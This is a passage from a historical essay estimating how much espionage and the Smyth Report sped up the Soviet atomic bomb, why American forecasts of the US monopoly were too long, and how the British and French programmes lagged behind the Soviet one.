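Groves's own standard supports that judgement. It allowed Smyth to publish results that a well-equipped laboratory might have needed up to two years to obtain, and the Soviet Union had very few such laboratories in 1945. The best example is the faster method of purifying uranium that Riehl took from the report. It probably saved months rather than years, since his group already had a slower method that worked, but a delay in purifying uranium would have delayed the whole project.

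The total saving is harder to judge. The historian Barton Bernstein, who wrote one of the reviews that Schweber and colleagues published together, cautions that much of the Soviet work is still secret and that the Smyth Report's exact contribution remains unclear. Jeremy Bernstein thinks the report mainly revealed how hard it was to produce the material for a bomb. That could have discouraged a poorer or less determined government. But a government already willing to spend almost anything on a bomb could use the report as a fairly good list of what it needed.

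### What the spies supplied

Espionage gave Moscow information earlier than the Smyth Report did, and in more detail. John Cairncross, a British official, supplied the 1941 British report that Beria had suspected was a trap. In March 1943, soon after taking charge of the project, Kurchatov assessed the British material received so far. According to Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb*, he considered it enormously valuable because it would let Soviet scientists skip much laborious work. It led him to take gaseous diffusion more seriously as a way to enrich uranium, though Soviet scientists had preferred the centrifuge. It also drew his attention to plutonium, which might make enrichment unnecessary. He asked Soviet intelligence to find out more about both.

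The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German communist and theoretical physicist who had fled to Britain from the Nazis. He started passing on secrets in Britain and continued after he went to the United States in December 1943. At Los Alamos, the American bomb design laboratory in New Mexico, he played a large part in developing the plutonium bomb. After the war he returned to Britain, worked on the British bomb and kept spying until 1948 or early 1949. He gave the Soviets information on enrichment, both types of American bomb and early ideas for a hydrogen bomb.

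Theodore Hall, the youngest physicist at Los Alamos, offered to help the Soviet Union in 1944, when he was 19. He described the plutonium bomb independently of Fuchs. David Greenglass, an army machinist at Los Alamos, handed over a sample of one of the bomb's parts. Other spies reported on production. Russell McNutt supplied designs for a plant at Oak Ridge, the main American enrichment site in Tennessee. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist, passed on information about a reactor in Canada and a tiny sample of uranium-235. A spy historians still haven't identified sent data on plutonium.

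By one count, the spies delivered about 10,000 pages of technical material. Gordin's figure of about 1,000 pages covers only those very relevant to the bomb, so the two counts may well be compatible.

Only Beria and Kurchatov saw all of these pages. The heads of the largest laboratories and their deputies could see some of them after signing a promise not to share what they read. Many Soviet physicists did not learn how much the spies had contributed until the late 1980s, and it shocked them. They had believed that they built the bomb on their own and that American talk of espionage was propaganda.

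The material was also hard to use. It was in English, often out of date, and patchy, because spies took whatever they could get. Beria worried that the Americans had planted some of it to mislead him, so he set up parallel laboratories to check it repeatedly. Having two sources at Los Alamos helped, since two people were much less likely to send the same false design.

In his Carnegie Council talk, Gordin said that none of the stolen documents showed the scale of anything, so the Soviets could not tell how big the factories had to be. He also said that Fuchs and Hall had conveyed only the basic idea of implosion, which seems to understate what the Soviets learned about the bomb itself. Holloway and von Hippel both hold that Soviet designers received the American design and tested a copy of it in 1949, which they could not have done with only the basic idea. Gordin's claim about the factories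 is more plausible.

### Oscar Seborer

Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified a fourth Soviet source at Los Alamos, an American named Oscar Seborer. He was studying electrical engineering when he joined the army in 1942. The army sent him to Oak Ridge and then, in December 1944, to Los Alamos. He left the United States with his brother's family in 1951 and died in Moscow in 2015. The FBI had known about him since 1955 but kept the story in its files for decades.

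The evidence that Seborer spied for the Soviets comes from an FBI informant in the American Communist Party and a 1947 KGB message. The informant spoke with Isidore Needleman, a lawyer who had worked for the Soviet trade agency in New York. Needleman wrote on a piece of paper that Seborer had given the Soviets "the formula for the 'A' bomb", then burned the paper. In the 1947 message, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, asked its officers in America to find a former Los Alamos source code-named Godsend. Godsend was one of three brothers in a group organised by someone at the same trade agency. The details fit Seborer and his family closely, so identifying him as Godsend looks sound.

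Klehr and Haynes write that "we only know that Seborer provided something". According to the 1947 message, his group had done hardly any spying, yet he and his brother believed that they would face execution if they went home. One possible explanation is that he had worked earlier for Soviet military intelligence, which ran its own spies. In 1944 the FBI secretly searched the New York apartment of a Soviet military intelligence officer and found notes on experiments at Oak Ridge. Seborer was at Oak Ridge at the time, but so was George Koval, an agent of that service.

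The New York Times suggested in January 2020 that Seborer probably knew more than the other three Los Alamos spies and was crucial in helping Moscow copy the bomb so quickly. Alan Carr, a historian at Los Alamos, found no support for this in the classified records there (*The Story of Oscar Seborer, Atomic Spy*, 2020). Seborer worked on electrical equipment for the plutonium bomb and helped prepare the 1945 test. His managers thought highly of him, but he saw only part of the project, and Fuchs knew far more. If Carr is right, Seborer could at most have helped with the 1949 bomb by confirming or filling in details of a design that Moscow was already getting from two physicists.

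### Estimates of the time saved

In the best-known estimate, Holloway says the Soviet Union would have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which would mean that the spies saved it two to three years. He bases this on the country's strength in physics, radiochemistry and engineering. Holloway knows the Soviet project better than almost any other Western historian, but he judged the range rather than calculating it task by task. Others put the saving at one to two years, also largely by judgement.

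Mark Kramer, who directs Cold War studies at Harvard, thinks espionage helped Soviet weapon scientists much more than they were willing to admit, by pointing them in the right direction and keeping them away from false leads. He doesn't estimate how much time it saved in his remarks in The Moscow Times' *Historians Unmask Fourth Soviet Spy in U.S. Manhattan Nuclear Project*.

Gordin is the main sceptic. In *Red Cloud at Dawn* he leaves open whether the stolen documents saved any time, because the Soviets put so much work into checking them. He grants that they "surely saved much uncertainty". In his talk he said that the Soviets would probably have managed without spies "in not much longer". Wellerstein also finds the time saved hard to quantify, since Soviet scientists redid all the work independently.

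But Soviet scientists could have spent a great deal of time redoing American work and still finished well before they would have without the documents. Checking a design is usually easier than inventing one, because the people checking it know what they are looking for and can ignore most of the alternatives.

Reducing uncertainty can also save time. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a project's plutonium will be ready in month 44. Designers working alone have an even chance of finishing in month 40 or month 60, but with a reliable stolen design they would certainly finish by month 40. If they would have finished in month 40 anyway, the stolen design saves no time, because they would still have to wait for the plutonium. If they would have finished in month 60, the bomb is ready in month 44 instead, 16 months sooner. The stolen design therefore saves 8 months on average, even though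 the designers could truthfully say they might well have been ready without it.

### What the second Soviet bomb shows

The second Soviet bomb, RDS-2, offers a partial check on these estimates. According to von Hippel, the designers tested RDS-1, their copy of the American bomb, before their own designs because they feared execution if the first test failed. RDS-2 was their own design, and it was smaller, lighter and more powerful than the copy. They tested it successfully on 24 September 1951, about 25 months after the first test.

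That date fits Holloway's range, but it could be misleading in either direction. The designers might have finished their own bomb sooner if they had not had to build a copy first, or if they had aimed only for a bomb that worked rather than an improved one. But their own design might have taken longer if they had not already built and exploded a plutonium bomb by 1951 with the help of stolen documents.

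The 1949 test had to wait for plutonium, so without the stolen drawings it would have come later only if designing the bomb had then taken longer than producing the plutonium.

Khariton's laboratory took about three years to get the bomb ready, even with a description of one that worked. Some of that time may have been spent waiting for plutonium, but the designers had strong reason to work quickly from the start because the original target was 1947. Without the description, they would probably have needed more than three years, and any work past the summer of 1949 would have delayed the test.

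Choosing the wrong type of bomb for plutonium was the most dangerous mistake Soviet scientists could have made. The Americans had hoped to use plutonium in the simpler type of bomb that they later dropped on Hiroshima. In mid-1944, after the first reactor-made plutonium reached Los Alamos, they found that it would not work in that design. They then needed about a year to develop implosion, with one of the best scientific teams ever assembled. Gordin considers the need for implosion the crucial thing that Fuchs and Hall revealed, and Soviet scientists could not have learned it from the Smyth Report.

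Working alone, Soviet physicists might have discovered the problem only when their own reactors had made enough plutonium to study, perhaps in 1948, and started on implosion two years later than they did. But they might also have predicted it, since Flerov, the physicist who wrote to Stalin in 1942, had helped to discover its cause, spontaneous fission, in 1940. The Nth Country Experiment of the 1960s, in which young American physicists designed an implosion bomb from published sources, suggests that the design did not require a genius.

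Even a bad mistake over plutonium would not have delayed the Soviet Union indefinitely, because it had highly enriched uranium by 1950 or 1951 and could have used it in a simpler, gun-type bomb. That design needs a lot of uranium, so the first bomb might have been ready in 1951 or 1952. This is the same range as Holloway's, and it doesn't depend on how quickly Soviet designers could have mastered implosion. It therefore seems most likely that the stolen design saved one to two years, with about three years as the upper limit. It is hard to believe that it saved no time, because the designers would have had to finish just as soon without a description of the bomb.

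### Production secrets against the bomb design

Stolen information about producing fissile material seems to have saved the Soviets no more time than the stolen design, although production was most of the work and set the date of the first test. The spies sent a lot about production, but much of the production information from Fuchs, Hall and McNutt concerned enrichment, which contributed nothing to the 1949 bomb. The Canadian reactor that Nunn May described used heavy water, and the Soviets had chosen graphite for theirs.

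The most useful production secret was probably a very general one, that a reactor could supply the material for a bomb. Kurchatov learned this in 1943, which let him begin designing a reactor more than two years before the Smyth Report came out. The head start saved much less than two years, because the shortage of uranium delayed the reactor anyway. He might also have reached the idea without spies, since American physicists had published some of the relevant discoveries in 1940. If he had learned about plutonium only from the Smyth Report, the first reactor might have started some months later, held up by its design or the supply of graphite instead of by uranium.

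Stolen papers helped less once the plants were running. Wellerstein notes that the Soviets had some espionage information about producing fissile material but had to work out most of it themselves. The production reactor still had problems for months after it started in 1948. Running such plants depends heavily on tacit knowledge, the skill people have that documents do not convey. A few spies who had worked at American sites, such as Koval and later Seborer, moved to the Soviet Union, but Soviet authorities didn't trust them enough to make much use of them.

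Stealing the bomb design probably saved the Soviet Union more time than stealing the production methods, even though design was a much smaller part of the project. The Smyth Report outlined the production methods, so the spies' information on them partly duplicated what any Soviet engineer could read by 1946. The report contained nothing about implosion. Groves's critics may have been right about the outline, but he had good reason to leave implosion out, because the omission could have delayed the Soviet bomb by a year or more if Fuchs and Hall had not already told Moscow about it.

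## Why the United States expected a longer monopoly

Groves expected the American lead to last far longer than it did. In the spring of 1945 he told the Interim Committee, a group of senior officials who advised on the bomb, that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build one. In his *Memorandum discussed with the President* (1945), Secretary of War Henry Stimson told Truman that no other nation could catch up for some years, but that the United States would almost certainly not stay ahead indefinitely.

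*How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) collects many of the forecasts that Americans made over the next four years. The table below adds the CIA's estimates, from *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005), and an early forecast by Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime research, from the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*. It also includes *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), by a group of project scientists in Chicago who opposed using the bomb on Japan without warning. Errors are calculated from the Soviet test of 29 August 1949.

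| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Soviet bomb expected | Error (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bush and Conant | autumn 1944 | late 1947 to late 1948 | 0.9 to 1.9 early |
| Groves, to the Interim Committee | spring 1945 | 1965 | 15.8 late |
| Franck and colleagues | June 1945 | August 1948 to August 1949 | 0.1 to 1.1 early |
| Groves, to the War Department | September 1945 | 1955 | 6.1 late |
| Groves, to the House | October 1945 | 1950 to 1965 | 1.1 to 16.1 late |
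| Leo Szilard | October 1945 | 1951 | 2.1 late |
| Groves, to the Senate | November 1945 | 1960 to 1965 | 11.3 to 16.3 late |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | December 1947 | 1.7 early |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 1951 | about 1.8 late |
| CIA | October 1946 | 1950 to 1953 | 0.3 to 4.3 late |
| CIA | December 1947 | 1953 or later | at least 3.3 late |
| Arthur Compton, head of the Chicago laboratory | May 1948 | 1952 or later | at least 2.7 late |
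| CIA | July 1948 to August 1949 | mid-1953 | 3.8 late |
| British Joint Intelligence Committee | July 1948 | January 1951 | 1.4 late |
| William Laurence, journalist | November 1948 | late 1952 | 3.2 late |

In twelve of the fifteen forecasts, even the earliest date was too late. Others gave no date. Oppenheimer wrote in 1948 that the Soviet Union would have no bomb "for a long time to come", and admitted in 1954 that this had been a bad guess. According to Houghton's *(W)Archives* (2014), Truman thought the Soviets would never match the American achievement.

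Some of these forecasts are hard to score, because the forecasters seldom said whether they meant a first test, a working plant or an arsenal. The Franck Report, for instance, predicted when other nations would "overcome our present head start", which probably means a first bomb. Gordin adds that "five years" gradually came to mean five years from whenever someone was speaking, so the predicted date moved later as time passed.

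Groves's estimate of fifteen to twenty years was for a project run in complete secrecy. In September 1945 he allowed three years for the science and five for the industrial problems if the Soviets made a major effort, and longer for a normal peacetime programme. Gordin treats this as a ten-year estimate. But science and construction can overlap, as they did in the Urals. With complete overlap, Groves's figures would give a total of five years and put the first Soviet bomb in September 1950, only a year after the actual test.

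### The attempt to buy up the ore

Groves was confident partly because the Combined Development Trust, a secret Anglo-American purchasing body, gave him control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, most of it in the Belgian Congo. Most other forecasters didn't know this. But uranium turned out to be reasonably plentiful. Little had been found before the war because industry hardly wanted it and few people had looked for it.

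In June 1945, Franck and colleagues had already pointed out that the old Czechoslovak mines lay outside Western control and that the Soviet Union was mining radium, which occurs in uranium ore. They thought a country covering a fifth of the earth's land was very unlikely to lack large uranium deposits. Gordin notes that the uranium monopoly did slow Kurchatov down, but only until German stocks and eastern European mines relieved the shortage.

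The CIA relied on the ore argument even more heavily than Groves did. Its analysts had almost no direct information about the Soviet project, so they estimated its progress from the uranium they thought it could get, using prewar geological surveys. They were physicists and engineers, many of them from the Manhattan Project's intelligence section, and may have trusted geological data more than reports from spies.

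The United States had a good report from a spy, a chemical engineer at Bitterfeld in the Soviet zone of Germany. In December 1946 he revealed that his factory was making very pure calcium for the Soviet Union. By January 1947 it was shipping at least six times as much in a month as the United States produced in a year. The only plausible use for so much calcium was making uranium metal, and shipping papers from July 1947 showed railway wagons of it leaving for Riehl's plant at Elektrostal. Wartime aerial photographs supported the engineer's production figures.

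The analysts calculated that the calcium could supply a programme with two plutonium reactors, but that the Soviet Union did not have enough ore for a programme that size. They concluded that the programme must be going badly, rather than that their ore figures were wrong.

A year later they raised their estimate of the reserves. In Hillenkoetter (1948), *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, the CIA's director told Truman that the Soviets might therefore have more bombs by 1955 than the agency had thought. He still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date of the first bomb, which suggests that a shortage of ore was not the main reason for expecting it so late.

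### Low opinions of Soviet industry

Groves understood how much American industry had contributed to the bomb, and he asked the companies involved whether Soviet industry could do the same. In May 1945 he telephoned G. W. Read of DuPont, the chemical company that had built the plutonium plant at Hanford. Read told him that workers at an ammonia plant DuPont had built in Moscow had let the machinery "pound itself to death". He said that even with the American blueprints, the Soviets would not live long enough to build a plant like Hanford.

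Four executives gave the Interim Committee more careful answers on 1 June. DuPont's president, Walter Carpenter, thought a plant like Hanford would take the Soviets at least four or five years, even if they had the basic plans. George Bucher of Westinghouse thought the Soviets could have an electromagnetic enrichment plant fully working in about three years if they used captured Germans. James Rafferty of Union Carbide estimated at least ten years for a gaseous diffusion plant. According to *The Manhattan Project*, the committee came away convinced that the United States was three to ten years ahead in production plants.

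Houghton writes that Groves grew more confident in his twenty-year estimate as he listened, but none of these estimates was that long. Rafferty's was the longest, and it was for a plant that the Soviets did not need for their first bomb. They needed only one working route to fissile material, so the quickest of the three mattered most. In 1948 Groves was still thinking of the whole American effort. He wrote in a magazine that the Soviets would have needed at least ten years even if they had received every American blueprint in August 1945, and he cited the weight of the drawings, more than 230 tons for Oak Ridge alone.

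The executives were right that the Soviets would be short of skilled workers and precision equipment. But they assumed the Soviet government was an ordinary one, and Gordin thinks that Groves and nearly everyone else failed to take Stalin into account.

### Espionage and the wrong starting date

American forecasters also knew little about what the Soviets had already learned. Gordin finds that none of the forecasts he collected explicitly allowed for espionage, and that Groves, who knew the most about it, seems to have ignored it. The CIA considered spying but believed it had not helped the Soviets, and held this view until at least July 1950, five months after the British arrested Klaus Fuchs.

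Many Americans also believed that the Soviet project had begun only after the war. A study for the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, later found that it had begun earlier, based largely on openly published Soviet scientific journals. Time magazine reported that the Soviets had started at about the same time as the Americans and had worked on the problem during most of the war.

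The American project was a very good guide to how long the Soviets would take, although Steury blames the CIA's mistake partly on using it as a timetable, and Houghton makes a similar criticism of Groves. In June 1947 the analysts assumed, as a worst case, that the Soviets had only just got a small reactor running and would go on at the American pace, which made January 1950 the earliest possible date. The Soviet reactor had started up in December 1946. If the analysts had known that and added the 31 months that the Americans took from first reactor to first test, they would have predicted July 1949, a month before the Soviet test.

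American analysts mistakenly dated the Soviet reactor about half a year too late and treated the American pace as the fastest possible. They then moved their most probable date for the Soviet bomb later, to 1953, as they became more confident in the ore shortage and in Western controls on equipment exports. Steury observes that the estimates became "more precise but less accurate".

The CIA does not seem to have given the subject much attention either. Its analytical office wrote about 80 estimates between 1946 and 1949, none of them devoted to the Soviet bomb. The October 1946 forecast was one paragraph in a paper on several weapons. The military services had their own reasons to prefer particular dates. The Air Force, which would deliver American bombs, expected a Soviet bomb soon, while the Navy, which had more to lose from an atomic age, expected it later.

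### Why the scientists came closer

Franck and colleagues wrote that Soviet physicists had understood the basic facts of nuclear power by 1940 and could retrace the American steps within a few years, even if the United States tried to hide them. Many project scientists had met their Soviet counterparts before the war and respected them. Groves didn't dispute that the Soviets could do the physics, but he thought that was the easy part of building a bomb.

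Groves was right about that, as the Soviet uranium shortage showed. The argument from shared physics also fits other countries badly. Franck and colleagues thought that British scientists already knew nearly as much as the Americans, and Bethe and Seitz applied their five-year estimate to France, China, Argentina, Sweden and Switzerland as well as Russia. Britain took seven years, and apart from the Soviet Union, none of the others came close to five. The scientists therefore seem to have been right about the Soviet Union partly by luck, because they paid less attention to the obstacles that Stalin managed to overcome.

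Scientists didn't all agree, either. According to State Department minutes from October 1945, an official claimed that all of them expected the secret to last five to fifteen years, a range too wide to guide policy. Szilard, who had signed the Franck Report in June, gave Congress an estimate of six years in October.

Gordin argues that people with more access to secrets generally gave longer forecasts. Groves, Compton and Oppenheimer fit the pattern, but Bush and Conant do not. Both men helped lead the American project, yet they expected a Soviet bomb within three or four years, roughly as long as the Americans themselves were taking. A forecaster who simply assumed that a determined rival would need about as long as the United States had needed would have been more accurate than almost every more elaborate estimate in the table, though only for the Soviet Union.

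### How the Americans found out

The United States was better prepared to detect a Soviet test than to predict one. Burr (2009), who edited the declassified documents for the National Security Archive, traces the detection system to September 1947, when General Dwight Eisenhower gave the job to the air force. By spring 1949, aircraft routinely carried filters over the North Pacific to catch radioactive dust.

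On 3 September 1949 a weather plane flew from Japan to Alaska, and technicians found radioactivity on its filters. It was the detection system's 112th alert, and the previous 111 had all come from natural events such as earthquakes. More planes went up to collect samples. The Americans also alerted the British, whose next routine flight was not due until 14 September, and the British sent aircraft to meet the same air mass north of Scotland. The US Navy also found traces of radioactivity in rainwater it had been collecting in Alaska and Washington.

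On 9 September CIA director Roscoe Hillenkoetter gave Truman a cautious report of abnormal radioactivity. According to Burr, Hillenkoetter's first hypothesis was an atomic explosion in Asia. Tracerlab, a private company, and the Los Alamos laboratory analysed the samples separately, and both found recent fission products. Weather experts traced the air back to its source and dated the explosion to the last days of August. The analysts also concluded that the bomb had used plutonium. Bush, Oppenheimer and other senior scientists reviewed the evidence and agreed.

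Truman announced the explosion on 23 September. Three days earlier the CIA's analysts, who had evidently not heard about the explosion, had issued another paper giving mid-1953 as the most probable date. Truman's announcement probably surprised the Soviet leaders as well, because they had hoped to keep the test secret and did not know that the Americans could detect it.

In October, Hillenkoetter told a congressional committee that the CIA's estimate had been off by only a few months. He was comparing the test with mid-1950, which the agency had called the earliest possible date. The chairman then read out the agency's most probable date, which was nearly four years after the test.

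### What the monopoly amounted to

In March 1946 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, an official American study of how to control atomic energy, listed "strategic stockpiles" first among the advantages of the monopoly. According to figures the American government later declassified, the stockpile held only 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, before growing to about 170 in 1949. Until 1948 the Air Force had only about thirty bombers adapted to carry atomic bombs.

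Historians doubt that this force could have decided a war with the Soviet Union, and American officers doubted it at the time. In May 1949 a military committee under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon assessed a plan to drop atomic bombs on seventy Soviet cities. It expected the attack to kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. It did not expect the attack alone to force a Soviet surrender or do much to stop the Red Army's advance into western Europe. The plan needed more than a hundred bombs, more than the United States had for most of its monopoly.

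Some American leaders nevertheless wanted to use the lead. Groves argued in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) that staying ahead would make the country much safer and peace more likely. James Byrnes, who became secretary of state that July, wanted to build bombs as fast as possible and use the monopoly to make the Soviets more manageable. Stimson suggested in July using it to change the character of the Soviet state, but by September he had decided this would not work and proposed approaching Moscow about controlling the bomb.

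In January 1946 Groves went further, writing that a truly realistic United States would let no country outside its firm alliances have atomic weapons, and would destroy such a country's capacity to make them before it became a threat. The case for this was stronger than the size of the stockpile suggests, because destroying a few plants takes far fewer bombs than defeating a country, and until 1949 the Soviets could not have retaliated with atomic weapons.

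But the Americans would have had to know where the plants were and when they were nearly finished. They had no agents in the Soviet Union, and in August 1949 they thought a Soviet bomb was probably almost four years away. They would also have had to be willing to attack. Hancock, a member of the American delegation on international control, doubted in 1946 that the country would drop atomic bombs on a nation merely for breaking the rules.

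People who expected a long monopoly tended to favour relying on it, while those who expected a short one, such as Bush, Conant and the Chicago scientists, wanted an agreement on international control. A twenty-year lead would have given the United States time to build a large arsenal before confronting Stalin. The lead lasted four years, and the United States had only just begun to build that arsenal when the Soviets tested their own bomb.

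The monopoly may still have restrained Stalin somewhat. It did not stop him from blockading West Berlin in 1948, but Burr argues that having his own bomb made him bolder about supporting North Korea's invasion of the South in 1950. The communist victory in China in October 1949 probably encouraged him too, and it came so soon after the Soviet test that the two influences are hard to separate.

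## Britain and France, 1945–1960

In 1945 the Franck Report, written by scientists in Chicago, warned that the Soviet Union could catch up within a few years and said that British physicists already knew nearly as much as the Americans. This was a reasonable view, since British physicists had worked out that a bomb was feasible before the American government was convinced of it, and nineteen scientists from the British team later worked at Los Alamos. Yet Britain tested its first bomb on 3 October 1952, three years after the Soviet Union, which had only spies at Los Alamos. France tested its first bomb more than seven years after Britain.

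### The wartime mission

Britain's wartime work grew out of a memorandum that Frisch and Peierls wrote in March 1940. The government set up a committee, code-named MAUD, to study it, and by the spring of 1941 the committee was convinced that a uranium bomb would work. According to Fakley's *The British Mission*, Britain then wasted its early lead by hesitating. British officials had reservations about merging their project with the American one, and they did not propose going beyond exchanging information until August 1942. By then the US Army was running the American project and probably no longer thought that Britain had much to offer.

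The British looked into building a bomb alone but concluded that it could not be ready in time to affect the war in Europe. In August 1943 Churchill and Roosevelt signed the Quebec Agreement, which restored cooperation, and the British learned how far behind they were. The estimated cost of the American project had already passed a billion dollars, while Britain spent about half a million pounds that year. James Chadwick, the physicist who led the British mission, decided that his scientists should help the Americans rather than pursue a wartime project at home.

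Chadwick's decision meant that Britain ended the war with experienced people but no plants. About 35 British scientists had worked on electromagnetic enrichment at Berkeley, California. Others had worked on reactors in Montreal, in a joint laboratory with the Canadians. Most of the nineteen at Los Alamos had worked on implosion and on assembling the bomb, and six of them had led joint groups, but the Americans had kept them out of the groups that prepared plutonium and studied its chemistry and metallurgy. Groves said that the United States could have managed without the British. Fakley replies that nobody disputes how much Britain gained from taking part, whatever its scientists contributed.

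### The American law and the British decision

Churchill and Roosevelt had also agreed, in September 1944, that Britain and the United States would go on cooperating after the war. The American copy then disappeared, apparently because someone thought "Tube Alloys", the British code name for the bomb project, concerned naval guns and filed it accordingly. When the British sent a photocopy, Groves doubted that it was genuine.

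The agreement did not bind Truman in any case. In April 1946 he told the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, that the United States had no obligation to help Britain build atomic plants. In August he signed the Atomic Energy Act, which stopped Americans from sharing nuclear secrets even with allies. Congress was still debating the law when the British arrested Alan Nunn May, a physicist who had spied for Moscow in Canada, and it made the law stricter in response. Soviet espionage therefore helped Stalin's project and also set back Britain's by depriving it of American help.

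The law took effect on 1 January 1947. A week later, Attlee and a few of his ministers decided that Britain would build its own bomb. They feared that the United States would withdraw from Europe again, as it had after the First World War, and that Britain would stop being a great power. The foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, wanted a bomb "with a bloody Union Jack flying on top of it", according to *Test of Greatness*, a London Review of Books review of Brian Cathcart's history of the project. The reviewer thinks the point of having a bomb was to get the Americans to cooperate again.

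As with the Soviet project, the start date of the British one is debatable. Britain took 5.7 years counting from the decision to build a bomb in January 1947. But another committee of ministers had already authorised reactors at Windscale, on the north-west coast of England, to make plutonium. Counting from that committee's first meeting, in August 1945, the project took about seven years.

### What the scientists brought home

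William Penney, who had worked on the explosives side of the bomb at Los Alamos, led the British design team. Groves had trusted him more than he trusted most foreigners. According to the London Review of Books, Penney probably had a clear idea of the principles and components of a plutonium bomb when he started. But he did not know how to make plutonium in quantity, or how to design and assemble an actual weapon.

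Donald MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* describes how scientists who returned to Britain from Los Alamos compiled a manual from memory, because all of them except Klaus Fuchs had left their written records behind. They hoped the manual would spare Britain most of the work the Americans had done. Fuchs was especially useful because he had taken papers with him and remembered Los Alamos unusually well, having reported on it to Moscow.

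The manual described the bomb's components and how it worked very clearly, but it was much weaker on how to make them. The British knew little about plutonium metallurgy because the Americans had kept them away from it. They had to repeat many experiments because they no longer had the numerical results. They also had trouble with the explosives, although they had felt confident about that part. Penney's staff filled some of the gaps by improvising and others by questioning visiting American scientists.

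The British team meant to copy the American bomb, which seemed the safest choice because it had already worked. But Penney changed the design in September 1950, and the team changed it again in mid-1951. MacKenzie counts these changes as evidence that the British could not duplicate the original. The first change, at least, came from a safety requirement the British added themselves, not from a lack of skill. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon. They wanted the crew to finish assembling it in the air, and then worried that this could cause an accident.

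The team's difficulty making the parts is better evidence that the manual left a lot out. The team was still solving serious problems in the last months before the test, and was sure that the explosives were good enough only after trials in the summer of 1952.

### Where Britain lost three years

The dates on which each country's reactors started show when Britain fell behind the Soviet Union. The table includes France for comparison.

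| Step | Soviet Union | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experimental reactor | December 1946 | August 1947 | 1948 |
| First production reactor | June 1948 | October 1950 | January 1956 |
| First test | August 1949 | October 1952 | February 1960 |

Britain started its first reactor only eight months after the Soviet Union did. Its first production reactor, at Windscale, started 28 months after the Soviet one, and its first bomb test came 37 months after the Soviet test. More than half of that final gap opened while Britain was building its production reactors, and most of what Penney and his colleagues had learned at Los Alamos did not help with that work.

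The scientists who had been in Montreal could help more. They designed the larger of Britain's two experimental reactors, which started in July 1948, and Britain later drew on their experience to build Windscale. But none of them had built anything on the scale of the American plutonium plant, so missing information probably caused some of the delay at Windscale, though I would guess that most of it was due to Britain's priorities. Stalin had 45,000 people building his plutonium complex in the Urals, many of them prisoners. Attlee's government was also trying to rebuild the country, and it could not compel people to work as Stalin could.

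Staff seem to have been scarcer than money. The London Review of Books says that Penney's team fought government departments mainly for people, since money could be found. MacKenzie reports that other parts of the British state had different priorities and were reluctant to release skilled staff. Steel was short throughout postwar Britain and may have slowed the building work, but neither account emphasises this.

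British planners greatly underestimated how many staff the programme would need. In November 1944 they thought a postwar research establishment would need fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By the start of 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 staff, not counting industrial workers, and over 1,000 of them worked on weapons.

The time saved by the scientists from Los Alamos is harder to estimate. Plutonium was still scarce in the last year of the project, so an earlier design would have had to wait for it. But the designers finished only just in time. If they had started with nothing but the Smyth Report, they would probably have needed longer and delayed the test, perhaps by a year or two. They may have had more slack than that suggests, since they had time to change the design twice while Windscale was being built. Either way, the returning scientists helped Britain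 in roughly the way the stolen design helped the Soviet Union, by keeping design work from delaying the test, though they could not speed up the supply of plutonium.

### France's years without a decision

French physicists were among the leaders in nuclear research before the war. According to Bercegol's *Les choix techniques du nucléaire français* (2018), they were among the first to begin a secret study of a nuclear weapon, in 1939. They also understood early that heavy water would be useful in a reactor. *Résistance et Dissuasion* (2019), an exhibition guide from the French military archives (Service historique de la Défense), recounts how the French secured a supply of heavy water in early 1940 and smuggled it to London that June, as France was collapsing. French scientists then joined the Allied work in Britain and Canada.

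Bercegol says that the Americans kept French scientists out of the Manhattan Project, while MacKenzie says that some took part. Both are probably describing the scientists who worked in Canada, whose work was attached to the American project but peripheral to it. According to MacKenzie, they worked on producing fissile material, not on designing weapons.

France therefore came out of the war with experience in producing bomb material, roughly the opposite of what Britain's group had gained at Los Alamos. This was arguably more useful, because producing the material is the slow part of building a bomb. France's first reactor started in 1948, only about a year after Britain's, although the Germans had occupied the country for four years. It used heavy water, as the reactors in Canada did. France could also get uranium from its African colonies and Madagascar, and soon from mines at home, so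 it did not face the uranium shortage that Kurchatov had.

The French government founded its atomic energy commission, the Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), in October 1945, less than three months after Hiroshima. Coutrot (1981), in *La création du Commissariat à l'énergie atomique*, contrasts this speed with the slow compromises by which democracies usually modernise, and notes that governments of all political leanings continued to support the commission. But France had not yet decided to build a bomb. The commission's founding order mentioned national defence alongside science and industry without ranking them. In practice, the bomb came second to reactors for years because France hoped they would ease its shortages of energy and technical capacity.

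The French programme also faced political opposition. The commission's scientific head, the physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie, was a communist, and the communists opposed military uses of atomic energy. The government dismissed him in April 1950 and gradually removed other communists from the programme. Many people in France also believed that only a superpower could build a bomb. MacKenzie writes that the British test of 1952 undermined this belief. The test showed that a country about the size of France could afford a bomb.

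### Plutonium first, then a decision

France began building reactors that could make plutonium before it decided to build a bomb. In early 1951 the commission reorganised and gave its administrator most of the decision-making power. Pierre Guillaumat, who succeeded the first administrator, Raoul Dautry, after his death, drew up a joint programme for energy and defence. In 1952 parliament approved a programme of graphite reactors, which could make plutonium and needed neither heavy water nor enriched uranium. From 1953 the commission built three of them at Marcoule, in the south of France, with a plant to extract the plutonium. Bercegol notes that the reactors also supplied some electricity, and that the military purpose of the plutonium stayed confidential until 1958.

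At the end of 1954 the prime minister, Pierre Mendès France, set up a defence branch inside the commission and a committee on nuclear explosives. This is the usual start date for the French bomb project. Two weapons research centres followed in 1955. By 1957 the project employed more than 750 people, not counting those making plutonium, and that number tripled within two years.

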